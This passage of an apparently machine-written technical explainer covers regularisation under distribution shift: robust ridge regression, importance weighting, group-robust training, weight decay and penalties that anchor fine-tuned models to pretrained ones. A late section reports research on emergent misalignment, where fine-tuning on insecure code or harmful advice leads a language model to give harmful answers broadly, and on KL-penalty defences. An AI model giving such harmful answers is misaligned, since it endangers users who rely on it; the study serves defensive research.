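| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.503 | 0.597 | 0.600 |
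| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.577 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.833 | 1.100 | 1.300 |
| 0.9 | 0 | infinite | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.400 |

Small radii barely reduce the worst-case error and barely increase the error when no shift occurs. At ρ = 0.5, the robust fit lowers the worst-case error by 7%, but if no shift occurs, its error is 15% higher than necessary. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the coefficients reach zero when ρ equals the correlation between the unpenalised predictions and the labels, which is 0.89 here.

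### What the ball contains

Within the ball, a flat's floor area can change while its rent stays the same, which changes the relation between the two. In the worst case for the unpenalised fit at ρ = 0.5, flats with surprisingly high rents lose floor area and flats with surprisingly low rents gain it. The best slope for the resulting data is 0.6 instead of 1. A penalty is the right response because, as explained earlier, it shrinks a coefficient that will be weaker when the model is used.

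Random measurement error does less harm than worst-case error because it isn't aligned with the residuals. If floor area in the new district carries independent errors with a root mean square of 0.5, the unpenalised RMSE is 0.71 instead of 1.00, and the best λ is 0.25 instead of 0.41. Using the robust fit anyway raises the RMSE by about 1%.

The ball contains only distributions with the same rents as the sample. A district with larger flats and correspondingly higher rents is therefore outside it at every radius, although this is the simplest kind of covariate shift. Strictly, even P is outside, because its rents are not exactly those of the sample. Blanchet and colleagues also treat a version in which labels can move at the same transport cost as features, which changes the penalty to $\rho\sqrt{1+\|\beta\|^2}$.

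Including more shifts can also make predictions worse. Suppose every flat in the new district has one more unit of floor area and one more unit of rent. When the distance allows both to shift, this district is at distance 1.41. The unpenalised model predicts it as well as before, with an RMSE of 0.50, while the robust model for a ball of that radius has a coefficient of 0.54 and an RMSE of 0.82 there. The extra penalty protects against other distributions at the same distance, which may never occur. A guarantee about the worst distribution in a ball doesn't mean that the robust model will beat the unpenalised one on the distribution that arrives.

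### Exact fits without noise

A model with more features than examples can have a training RMSE of zero, and the worst-case error in the ball is then ρ times the length of the coefficient vector. Among exact fits, the one with the shortest vector therefore has the smallest worst-case error, and ridge regression approaches it as λ goes to zero. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a positive λ can do better than this fit on perturbed test inputs, even when the labels contain no noise.

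They study noiseless linear data with independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and a true coefficient vector of length 1. Each test input can move by up to ε, but only in directions perpendicular to the true coefficients, so its label remains correct. Let R be the ordinary squared risk and p the length of the part of the fitted vector that is perpendicular to the truth. The worst move adds εp to the size of each error. For Gaussian errors the average size is $\sqrt{2R/\pi}$, and squaring and averaging gives the robust risk

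$$R_\varepsilon=R+2\varepsilon p\sqrt{\frac{2R}{\pi}}+\varepsilon^2p^2 .$$

The next table evaluates their formulas for twice as many features as examples.

| λ | Squared error along the truth | p² | R | $R_\varepsilon$, ε = 0.4 | $R_\varepsilon$, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.766 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.746 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.780 | 1.11 |
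| very large | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Raising λ loses some of the true signal but removes weight from irrelevant directions. Ordinary risk counts the two errors equally and is lowest at λ = 0. Robust risk counts the irrelevant weight more, so at ε = 0.4 it is lowest at about λ = 0.2. This matches the earlier rule for covariate shift, that the best penalty is stronger when Q gives extra weight to directions without signal. Donhauser and colleagues show that protecting against these perturbations also protects against equally large shifts in the input mean.

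The gain in this example is under 3%. In the last column, no fitted model does better than predicting zero for every case, so a practitioner who required robustness at ε = 1 would have no model to use.

Donhauser and colleagues find the same benefit for logistic regression trained on perturbed inputs. Once the model classified every perturbed training example correctly, lowering λ much further raised its error on both clean and perturbed test data. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that the penalty favours coefficient vectors concentrated on few features. This helps because their true vector has only one non-zero coefficient, and they do not claim the same benefit for a dense one.

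These results don't show that exact fitting is itself harmful, because in the noiseless model the true coefficients also fit the training data exactly and have zero robust risk. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) similarly points out that the theory of Donhauser and colleagues leaves open whether other exact fits would be more robust. Donhauser and colleagues also used the oracle value of λ in their regression plots, whereas someone validating on clean data from P would have chosen zero.

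### Weighting examples that the model already fits

Practitioners can often name the groups that might become more common. They can then use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by how many times as common such examples are under Q as under P. This shifts the errors of a linear model that cannot fit all the training data to examples that matter less, but it has no such effect on a model that fits every example, because there are no training errors to shift.

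Ridge regression shows exactly how λ controls the effect. Let example i have weight $w_i$, and suppose the training inputs are perpendicular to each other, as is nearly true with many more features than examples. If the features have variance 1 and φ is again the aspect ratio, the model reproduces the fraction

$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\lambda/w_i}$$

of label i. A weight of 10 therefore acts like a tenth of the penalty, for that example alone. With φ = 10 and λ = 10, examples of weight 1 and weight 10 have 50% and 91% of their labels reproduced. With λ = 0.01 the figures are 99.9% and 99.99%, and at λ = 0 the weights have no effect at all.

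For a classifier trained on log loss, the effect of the example weights fades as training proceeds. Suppose there is one positive example at x = 1 with weight 256, one negative example at x = −1 with weight 1, and the score is cx + b. For any large c, the best b is about half the natural logarithm of 256, or 2.8, so the boundary between the classes is at −2.8/c. Without a penalty, a larger c always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing c and the boundary moves back towards the midpoint. A penalty on c² with strength λ stops this movement. The boundary settles at −0.28 with λ = 0.00004 and at −0.57 with λ = 0.01.

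Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result, because the network could still fit them all.

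A squared penalty of 0.001 restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the size of the model's weights, which dropout does not limit. They also object that λ is a strange way to control importance weighting, since the ratio of Q to P does not indicate how large λ should be. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, and reweighting the loss did not undo the change.

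Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain formally why the effect of the weights fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from later theory that when training stops after finitely many steps, as it does in practice, weights can still matter through their effect on the margin (the distance between the examples and the boundary). The same weights can therefore produce different models at different values of λ or after different amounts of training.

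### A strong penalty helps only the group-robust objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training for short, minimises the average loss of whichever training group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The worst group's average loss is also the worst average loss over all mixtures of the groups. To minimise it, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The training data must have group labels, but the model doesn't need them once it is in use.

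If a network fits every training example, every group's loss is close to zero. Ordinary training and group-robust training then have almost the same minimum, and group-robust training has little reason to prefer a different model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested whether stronger regularisation would make the objective matter. They used three data sets:

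- Waterbirds has photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which match the type of bird in 95% of training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities labelled by whether their hair is blond. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are correlated with contradiction, and the smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 pairs.

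The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with worst-group training accuracy in brackets. The standard λ for the image networks was 0.0001, and the strong λ was 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping, another form of regularisation, meant training for one pass through the images or three through the sentence pairs.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
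|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 (100.0) | 76.9 (100.0) |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 (35.7) | 84.6 (97.5) |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 (7.1) | 86.0 (74.2) |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 (99.9) | 41.1 (100.0) |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 (40.4) | 86.7 (93.4) |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 (14.2) | 88.3 (85.1) |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 (99.9) | 66.4 (99.0) |
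| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 (78.6) | 77.7 (83.3) |

The strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy only under group-robust training. Under ordinary training, it lowered that accuracy by almost 39 points on Waterbirds. The drop on CelebA is too small to distinguish from chance, because the reported standard errors imply only about 180 test images in the worst group. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty.

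The training accuracies explain the pattern. A strongly penalised network can't fit every training example, so it must make some errors. Ordinary training concentrates them in the smallest group, because getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong lowers average accuracy by about one percentage point. Group-robust training prevents this concentration, and the strong penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy in each group. The penalty doesn't direct the model away from the background. Similarly, ridge regression in the rent example could move weight onto the number of photographs.

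Average accuracy doesn't show how much a strong penalty hurts the worst group. Under ordinary training on CelebA, the strong penalty raised average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%, so in-distribution validation would have selected it. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 39.

Two details complicate the explanation. First, λ was not the only thing that changed, because the runs with a strong penalty also needed a learning rate 10 or 100 times smaller to keep training stable. Second, on Waterbirds with the standard penalty, group-robust training beat ordinary training by 17 points even though both networks fitted every training image, and the theory gives no reason to expect a large difference in that case. The test set is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, though variation between training runs may account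 for part of it.

Sagawa and colleagues then tuned the penalty and stopping time of each method on worst-group validation accuracy. Ordinary training reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Giving every group equal weight raised the image results to 88.0% and 83.3% but lowered MultiNLI to 64.8%. Group-robust training achieved 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, helped by some additional tuning on the image data, and no λ in the grid brought ordinary training to those levels. For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights reproduces the group-robust solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem, and for networks they may not exist.

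The additional tuning adjusted a correction for group size. Small groups have larger gaps between training and test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With C = 2, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. With the strong penalty, tuning C raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

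The groups don't have to be exactly right. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's gender label with a label for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes to make 64 groups, accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%. But wearing lipstick is closely related to gender, so this result is weak evidence about groups that miss the spurious feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

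An approach that takes less compute is to refit only the trained network's last layer, a linear classifier, on data chosen or weighted to balance the groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue that this is enough for robustness to spurious correlations. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines which loss weights are best for the refit, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines why the method works as well as it does.

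The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues used on images passes 2,048 features to its last layer. If those features already separate the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, the effect of weighting the groups will fade unless the fit is penalised. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest avoids this, since removing examples changes the fit at any λ, but it leaves only 224 images for 2,048 coefficients. The λ that suited the full data set is unlikely to suit the refit, so the sweep has to be repeated on the balanced set.

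### Setting the radius and the penalty

For a linear model, the most defensible radius is based on knowledge of the features. If checks on a sample of flats show that the floor areas landlords report have a root-mean-square error of 0.2 standard deviations, 0.2 is a reasonable limit for that feature. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor suggest choosing each limit so that a disturbance has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding it, and they give a bound for cases where only the mean and covariance of the disturbance are known. Features should first be put on a common scale, because otherwise the same radius allows a different relative error in each one.

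Blanchet and colleagues offer a rule that needs no validation data. It picks the smallest ball that, with 95% confidence say, contains some distribution for which the true coefficients are the best fit. In the floor-area example the rule gives $\rho=\sqrt{0.77/n}$, which is 0.088 for 100 flats and 0.009 for 10,000. For the ℓ1 penalty with d features and normal noise, they give a radius of

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

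where 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first factor is 2.75, but the paper's Theorems 5 and 7 imply its square root, 1.66, so the printed rule penalises more than the guarantee needs.

In simulations with 300 features, this approach gave a test error of 122.6 with 350 examples, compared with 117.3 for cross-validation and 702.7 without a penalty. On a diabetes data set, the corresponding errors were 0.60, 0.57 and 1.38. All the test data came from the training distribution. The rule covers sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows. More data does not shrink a shift between districts, so a team that worries about a shift should keep the part of the radius meant for it fixed, even though cross-validation on P will keep lowering λ.

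One can check an existing ridge fit by calculating the radius $\rho=\lambda\|\hat\beta\|/\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{train}}$ and asking whether features could plausibly move that far. The radius is too large if the guaranteed error is barely lower than the error of a constant prediction. In the floor-area example, the guaranteed error at ρ = 0.8 is 1.10, while predicting the average rent for every flat gives an error of 1.12.

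With known groups, the practitioner should choose the objective before λ and run a separate sweep for each objective. Comparing worst-group accuracy on training and validation data then shows which way to move:

| Worst-group accuracy | Likely problem | Example above |
|---|---|---|
| Near 100% in training, much lower in validation | λ is too small for the objective to matter | CelebA, group-robust, standard penalty |
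| Low in both, under ordinary training | The objective is sacrificing the group | Waterbirds, ordinary, strong penalty |
| Falling in both as λ grows, under group-robust training | λ is too large | None |

The validation set needs enough examples of the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues were able to balance bird types across backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set because they had made the images. A random fifth of data as skewed as the training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 85% measured on 14 images has a standard error of almost 10 points. With so few examples, pooling several random splits or moving more of the rare group into validation is better than trusting a difference of a few points between two values of λ.

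## Weight decay, early stopping and staying close to a pretrained model

In the image experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, early stopping helped group-robust training about as much as a strong penalty did. Linear regression shows why the two can act alike. For neural networks, the weight decay coefficient λ alone is a poor measure of shrinkage, which also depends on the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. A fine-tuned network can also shrink towards its pretrained weights instead of zero.

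### Early stopping as a penalty

Suppose gradient descent starts from zero coefficients and minimises the average squared error with learning rate η. Along a direction where the training inputs have variance $s_j$, each step closes a fraction $2\eta s_j$ of the gap to the unpenalised estimate. After t small steps, the fit has multiplied that estimate by

$$1-(1-2\eta s_j)^t\approx 1-e^{-2\eta t s_j}.$$

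In linear regression, ridge regression multiplies the component of the least-squares solution along the $j$-th eigenvector of $X^\top X$ by $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$, where $s_j$ is the eigenvalue. When $s_j$ is small, this factor is about $s_j/\lambda$. Gradient descent started from zero and stopped after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ multiplies the same component by about $2\eta t s_j$, so the two methods match when $\lambda = 1/(2\eta t)$. For these components, training for twice as long therefore acts like halving the penalty.

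| Variance of the inputs | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Early stopping, 2ηt = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Early stopping has a sharper cut-off. It leaves the high-variance directions almost untouched and still suppresses the low-variance ones.

Early stopping and ridge regression can have the same error on P but different errors under shift. In the earlier example with floor area and photographs, ridge regression at λ = 0.2 had an error of 0.034 on P and 0.130 in the district with unrelated photographs. Gradient descent stopped at the same error on P has an error of 0.170 in that district, because it gives photographs a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.20. The weight on photographs peaks early in training and would return to zero if training continued.

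### What weight decay does under SGD and AdamW

The force that opposes weight decay differs between the two optimisers. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a weight settles where λ times the weight balances the gradient of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 therefore makes the same λ ten times weaker relative to the loss.

AdamW rescales gradients, so each gradient update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, whatever the scale of the loss. In the usual implementation, the learning rate also multiplies the decay coefficient λ, so decay cancels the largest gradient updates when a weight's magnitude is about 1/λ. A λ of 5 therefore keeps weights below about 0.2, while a λ of 0.01 would let them reach about 100.

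PyTorch's AdamW has a default weight decay of 0.01 (*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, 2025). Decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to act, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.00001, typical of fine-tuning, the default would need ten million steps. Over 1,000 steps it shrinks the weights by only 0.01%, so comparing the default with zero decay in such a run hardly tests regularisation.

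Values of λ are hard to compare across set-ups. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 97. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but does well on held-out examples only much later, and looked for the weight decay that gave the shortest delay. The best value was 0.001 for a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) under SGD and 5, or 5,000 times as large, for a transformer under AdamW.

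Much of that ratio comes from a difference in units. The perceptron had a learning rate of 0.03 and a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the long-run effect of each step by 10. The transformer had a learning rate of 0.001. Assuming the usual PyTorch implementations, weight decay shrank the perceptron's weights by 0.03% per step and the transformer's by 0.5%, 17 times as much.

Even that factor is uncertain, because Manir and Rupa chose λ = 5 from three runs per value, but over five runs the average delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. With λ = 1, the shrinkage per step is only about three times the perceptron's. The perceptron's upper limit was much clearer, since at λ = 0.002 no run fit the training set within 60,000 steps.

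Five networks of the same width grokked when their root-mean-square weight was between 0.016 and 0.025, although λ ranged from 0.0005 to 5. Each figure comes from one run, but the narrow range of weight sizes is a reason to record the size of the final weights alongside λ.

The best decay can also change with the size of the network. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that, in compute-optimal training, making the product of learning rate and weight decay proportional to 1/width² reduces the drift in the best learning rate. With a fixed number of steps, weight decay consistently hurt final performance. These results, like the grokking results, concern data from the training distribution, so they help to transfer a λ between networks but not to choose one for Q.

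### Weight decay can change the rule a network applies

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to follow its matching opening bracket. The out-of-distribution strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so the counting rule accepts all of them and the nesting rule rejects all of them.

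Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. All 60 one-layer models trained with a decay of 0.001 or 0.01 used the counting rule.

Weight decay made the models more consistent but not more accurate. Li and colleagues score answers on the new strings by the nesting rule, so a model that follows the counting rule scores 0%. A model that follows the first-symbol rule scores about 55%, because about 55% of the new strings begin with a closing bracket. By this measure, decay lowered the average accuracy of one-layer models from about 33% to 0%. Whether this is a loss depends on which rule the user wanted, which the training data do not determine.

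The direction of the effect also changed with depth, as weight decay moved two-layer models towards the nesting rule and three-layer models towards the counting rule. Decay that helps a two-layer model may therefore not help a deeper one.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule survives in circuits that the network needs early in training and later suppresses on familiar data, and that weight decay removes these circuits. Early stopping when in-distribution accuracy levels off would not have the same effect, because models that learned the nesting rule often settled on it long after that point.

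These effects are puzzlingly large. The learning rate was 0.0001 and each model saw a million strings, so in standard AdamW a weight decay of 0.001 could shrink a weight by at most 10% over the run, even if each step used only one string. Either a little shrinkage is enough to change which rule the model learns, or the optimiser applied the decay in a stronger form. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the data also changed out-of-distribution accuracy, often by more than 10 points and in one case by more than 90.

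### Mixed results on image data

In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) tested weight decay on four image data sets with spurious correlations or new environments, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They trained small classifiers on frozen features and combined decays of 0, 0.001 and 0.1 with three learning rates. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the data sets. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every training environment.

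| Training method | Learning rate | No decay | Decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.001 | 51.1 | 60.5 |
| Group-robust | 0.0001 | 53.4 | 58.2 |
| Group-robust | 0.001 | 58.3 | 49.3 |

A weight decay of 0.1 lowered average and worst-group accuracy at every learning rate, both for last-layer retraining and for Feng and colleagues' method of swapping parts of images during training.

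These are averages over three seeds, and similar runs varied by about 3 points, so the 5-point gain is only about two standard errors and the 9-point changes are about four. The reversal for group-robust training is plausible because the learning rate multiplies the weight decay, so raising it tenfold also makes the shrinkage per step ten times stronger. But a larger product of learning rate and weight decay helped invariant risk minimisation, so no single value suits all methods.

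For invariant risk minimisation, worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points while accuracy averaged over groups stayed at about 72%, so the gain would have been easy to miss from the average alone. In the camera-trap results of Miller and colleagues, the networks with the best scores used no weight decay. Together, those results and these sweeps give no general reason to raise weight decay before a shift.

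### Shrinking towards pretrained weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls a fine-tuned network towards zero, and so away from what it learned in pretraining. The alternative is to penalise distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2 .$$

Setting $\theta_0$ to zero gives the usual squared penalty. The pretrained weights act as an anchor, and a larger λ now means less change.

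Suppose the letting agency has a rent model from other districts and a small sample from the new one. For a single feature with variance 1, let the pretrained coefficient be $\bar\beta$, the true coefficient in the new district β, and the unpenalised estimate from the new sample $\hat b$, with variance v. The anchored fit is

$$\hat\beta=a\,\hat b+(1-a)\,\bar\beta,\qquad a=\frac1{1+\lambda},$$

and its expected squared error is $(1-a)^2(\beta-\bar\beta)^2+a^2v$. The best λ is therefore $v/(\beta-\bar\beta)^2$. The closer the anchor is to the truth, the stronger the penalty should be.

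The next table uses β = 1 and v = 0.25, so the error without a penalty is 0.25.

| Pretrained coefficient | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary ridge) | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.748 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.225 | 1.677 |

A good anchor cuts the error to about a sixth of that of ordinary ridge regression. A bad anchor does little harm if the agency retunes λ, but if the agency keeps the λ that suited the good anchor, the error rises to nearly seven times that of the unpenalised fit.

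Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed this penalty in 2018 as L2-SP, for "starting point", and tested it on image networks. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning every layer can distort pretrained features and do worse out of distribution than fitting only the last layer, even when it does better in distribution. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. In the single-feature example, interpolating the weights in this way is exactly equivalent to the anchored penalty, with a as the fine-tuned model's share. For a network the match is only approximate, but interpolation lets a practitioner try many regularisation strengths after one fine-tuning run.

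### Directions that the new data do not cover

Anchoring has its largest effect on coefficients about which the fine-tuning data contain no information. If every flat in the new sample is equally far from the station, ordinary ridge regression sets the coefficient for nearness to zero, while an anchored fit keeps the pretrained value.

*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) analyses what happens as the penalty shrinks to zero when there are more features than examples. Of all the models that fit the new data exactly, the method gives the one closest to a model pretrained on other data. This solution matches the smallest-norm exact fit to the new data alone in the directions the new examples span, and keeps the pretrained coefficients in all other directions.

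Let d be the number of features, $n_s$ the number of pretraining examples, and r the squared distance between the true coefficients of the two data sets, divided by the squared length of the new ones. For uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1, the anchored fit beats the shortest exact fit on average exactly when r < 1 and

$$\mathrm{SNR}\,(1-r)>\frac{d}{d-n_s-1},$$

where SNR is the squared length of the new coefficients divided by the noise variance in pretraining.

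With 1,000 features, 50 new examples, an SNR of 10, noise variance 1 in both data sets and r = 0.4, the shortest exact fit to the new data has an excess risk of 9.55. Anchoring to a model pretrained on 591 examples, the best number in this setting, lowers the risk to 7.56. Anchoring to one pretrained on 900 examples raises it to 13.06, although the relation between the two data sets is the same. An unpenalised fit with nearly as many examples as features is extremely noisy, and anchoring carries that noise into the new model. The regularisation used in pretraining therefore affects how much we should trust the anchor.

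*Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (Lyu, Guo and Liu, 2026) studies a positive penalty with a loss that limits the influence of outliers. In its error formula, the pretrained model affects the error only through its distance from the true coefficients, multiplied by the penalty strength. A changed relation and noisy pretraining therefore increase the error equally if they leave the pretrained model equally far from the true coefficients.

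### Penalising changed predictions

Distance between weights is a crude measure for a language model, because some small changes to weights alter many predictions and some large ones alter few. Fine-tuning methods therefore often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned model, p, and those of the original, $p_0$:

$$\text{log loss on the new task}+\lambda\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_0(v)} .$$

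Here v runs over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and training averages or sums the penalty over positions in some text.

The choice of text matters. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared change in the prediction. Suppose direction j has variance $s_j$ in the fine-tuning data and $g_j$ in the data where we measure the penalty. If the directions are uncorrelated in both, and λ absorbs the constants, the fit moves from the pretrained coefficient towards the new estimate by the fraction

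$$\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda g_j}.$$

If $g_j$ is measured on the fine-tuning data, it equals $s_j$, and at λ = 1 every coefficient moves halfway. The result changes if $g_j$ is measured on general data where one direction has variance 1 and another has variance 0.01, while both have variance 1 in the fine-tuning data. At the same λ, the first coefficient still moves halfway, but the second moves 99% of the way. The penalty then limits changes that would affect general use and allows those that mainly affect the new task.

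*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) takes the second approach. In its experiments, language models learn made-up verbs such as "blorked", with the penalty measured at each update on 100 sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The formula sums the divergence over all tokens instead of averaging it, so with 20 tokens per sentence, a given λ would be 2,000 times as strong as it would be on a per-token average.

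### Forgetting in language models

These penalties address the risk of forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Forgetting can be severe. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters performed worse than an original one with 1.5 billion. The paper's remedy combines a KL penalty with replay, which mixes data resembling the original training data into fine-tuning. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, forgetting almost disappeared, but performance on the new task was slightly worse. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model did slightly better on the new task than with standard fine-tuning and still forgot substantially less.

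A weak penalty can therefore be worth using even for someone who cares mostly about the new task. The coefficients do not carry over to other set-ups, because replay also contributed to the results and the scale of the KL term varies between implementations.

The divergence a run reaches is easier to compare. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts forgetting. At similar performance on that task, models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards their own answers, forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning on given answers. In a small experiment with digits, supervised training on suitably chosen labels matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting, which suggests that what the model learns matters more than the algorithm.

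*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning did not increase forgetting. This may be because reinforcement learning already stays close to the original model, so an explicit penalty adds little. However, training without the penalty became unstable, and the researchers needed several attempts, restarting from the previous task, to get a run that converged, so the result describes only successful runs.

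*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that across 48 fine-tuning settings, most runs ended at a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and the helpfulness score collapsed beyond 0.3. The limit may differ for other models, but a run whose divergence is far above that of earlier successful runs is worth checking, whatever its λ.

### Stopping unwanted behaviour from spreading

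Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether regularisation prevents this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four harmful data sets, with and without a KL penalty (λ = 0.1) measured on the fine-tuning data. Another language model judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it rated coherent but harmful.

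| Harmful training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, λ = 0.1 | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut harmful answers to general questions by 90% to 92%, but the behaviour that the data taught also fell by 31% to 62%. That behaviour is undesirable, but Kaczér and colleagues use it to measure how much a penalty obstructs narrow learning in general. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because each comes from a single run and the researchers chose λ for its balance between such measures. The pattern recurs on all four data sets and in a larger model.

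The result depended on how distance was measured. A penalty on changes in the network's internal activations, with a coefficient of 1, had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. The KL penalty's protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary question-and-answer examples into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Harmful general answers fell by 94% on average, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour about as well as they did without any defence. Where such examples are available, adding them is a good alternative to increasing λ.

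### When the anchor is wrong for the new domain

An anchored penalty does the most harm when the new task contradicts what the original model learned. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task in which the operators swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but with the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On the unaltered version, the penalised model scored 48%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning.

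The formula for the penalty suggests why. If a model assigns probability 1 to the right token, its divergence at that position is $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the probability the original model gave that token. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 if $p_0$ was one half and 1.4 if it was one in a million.

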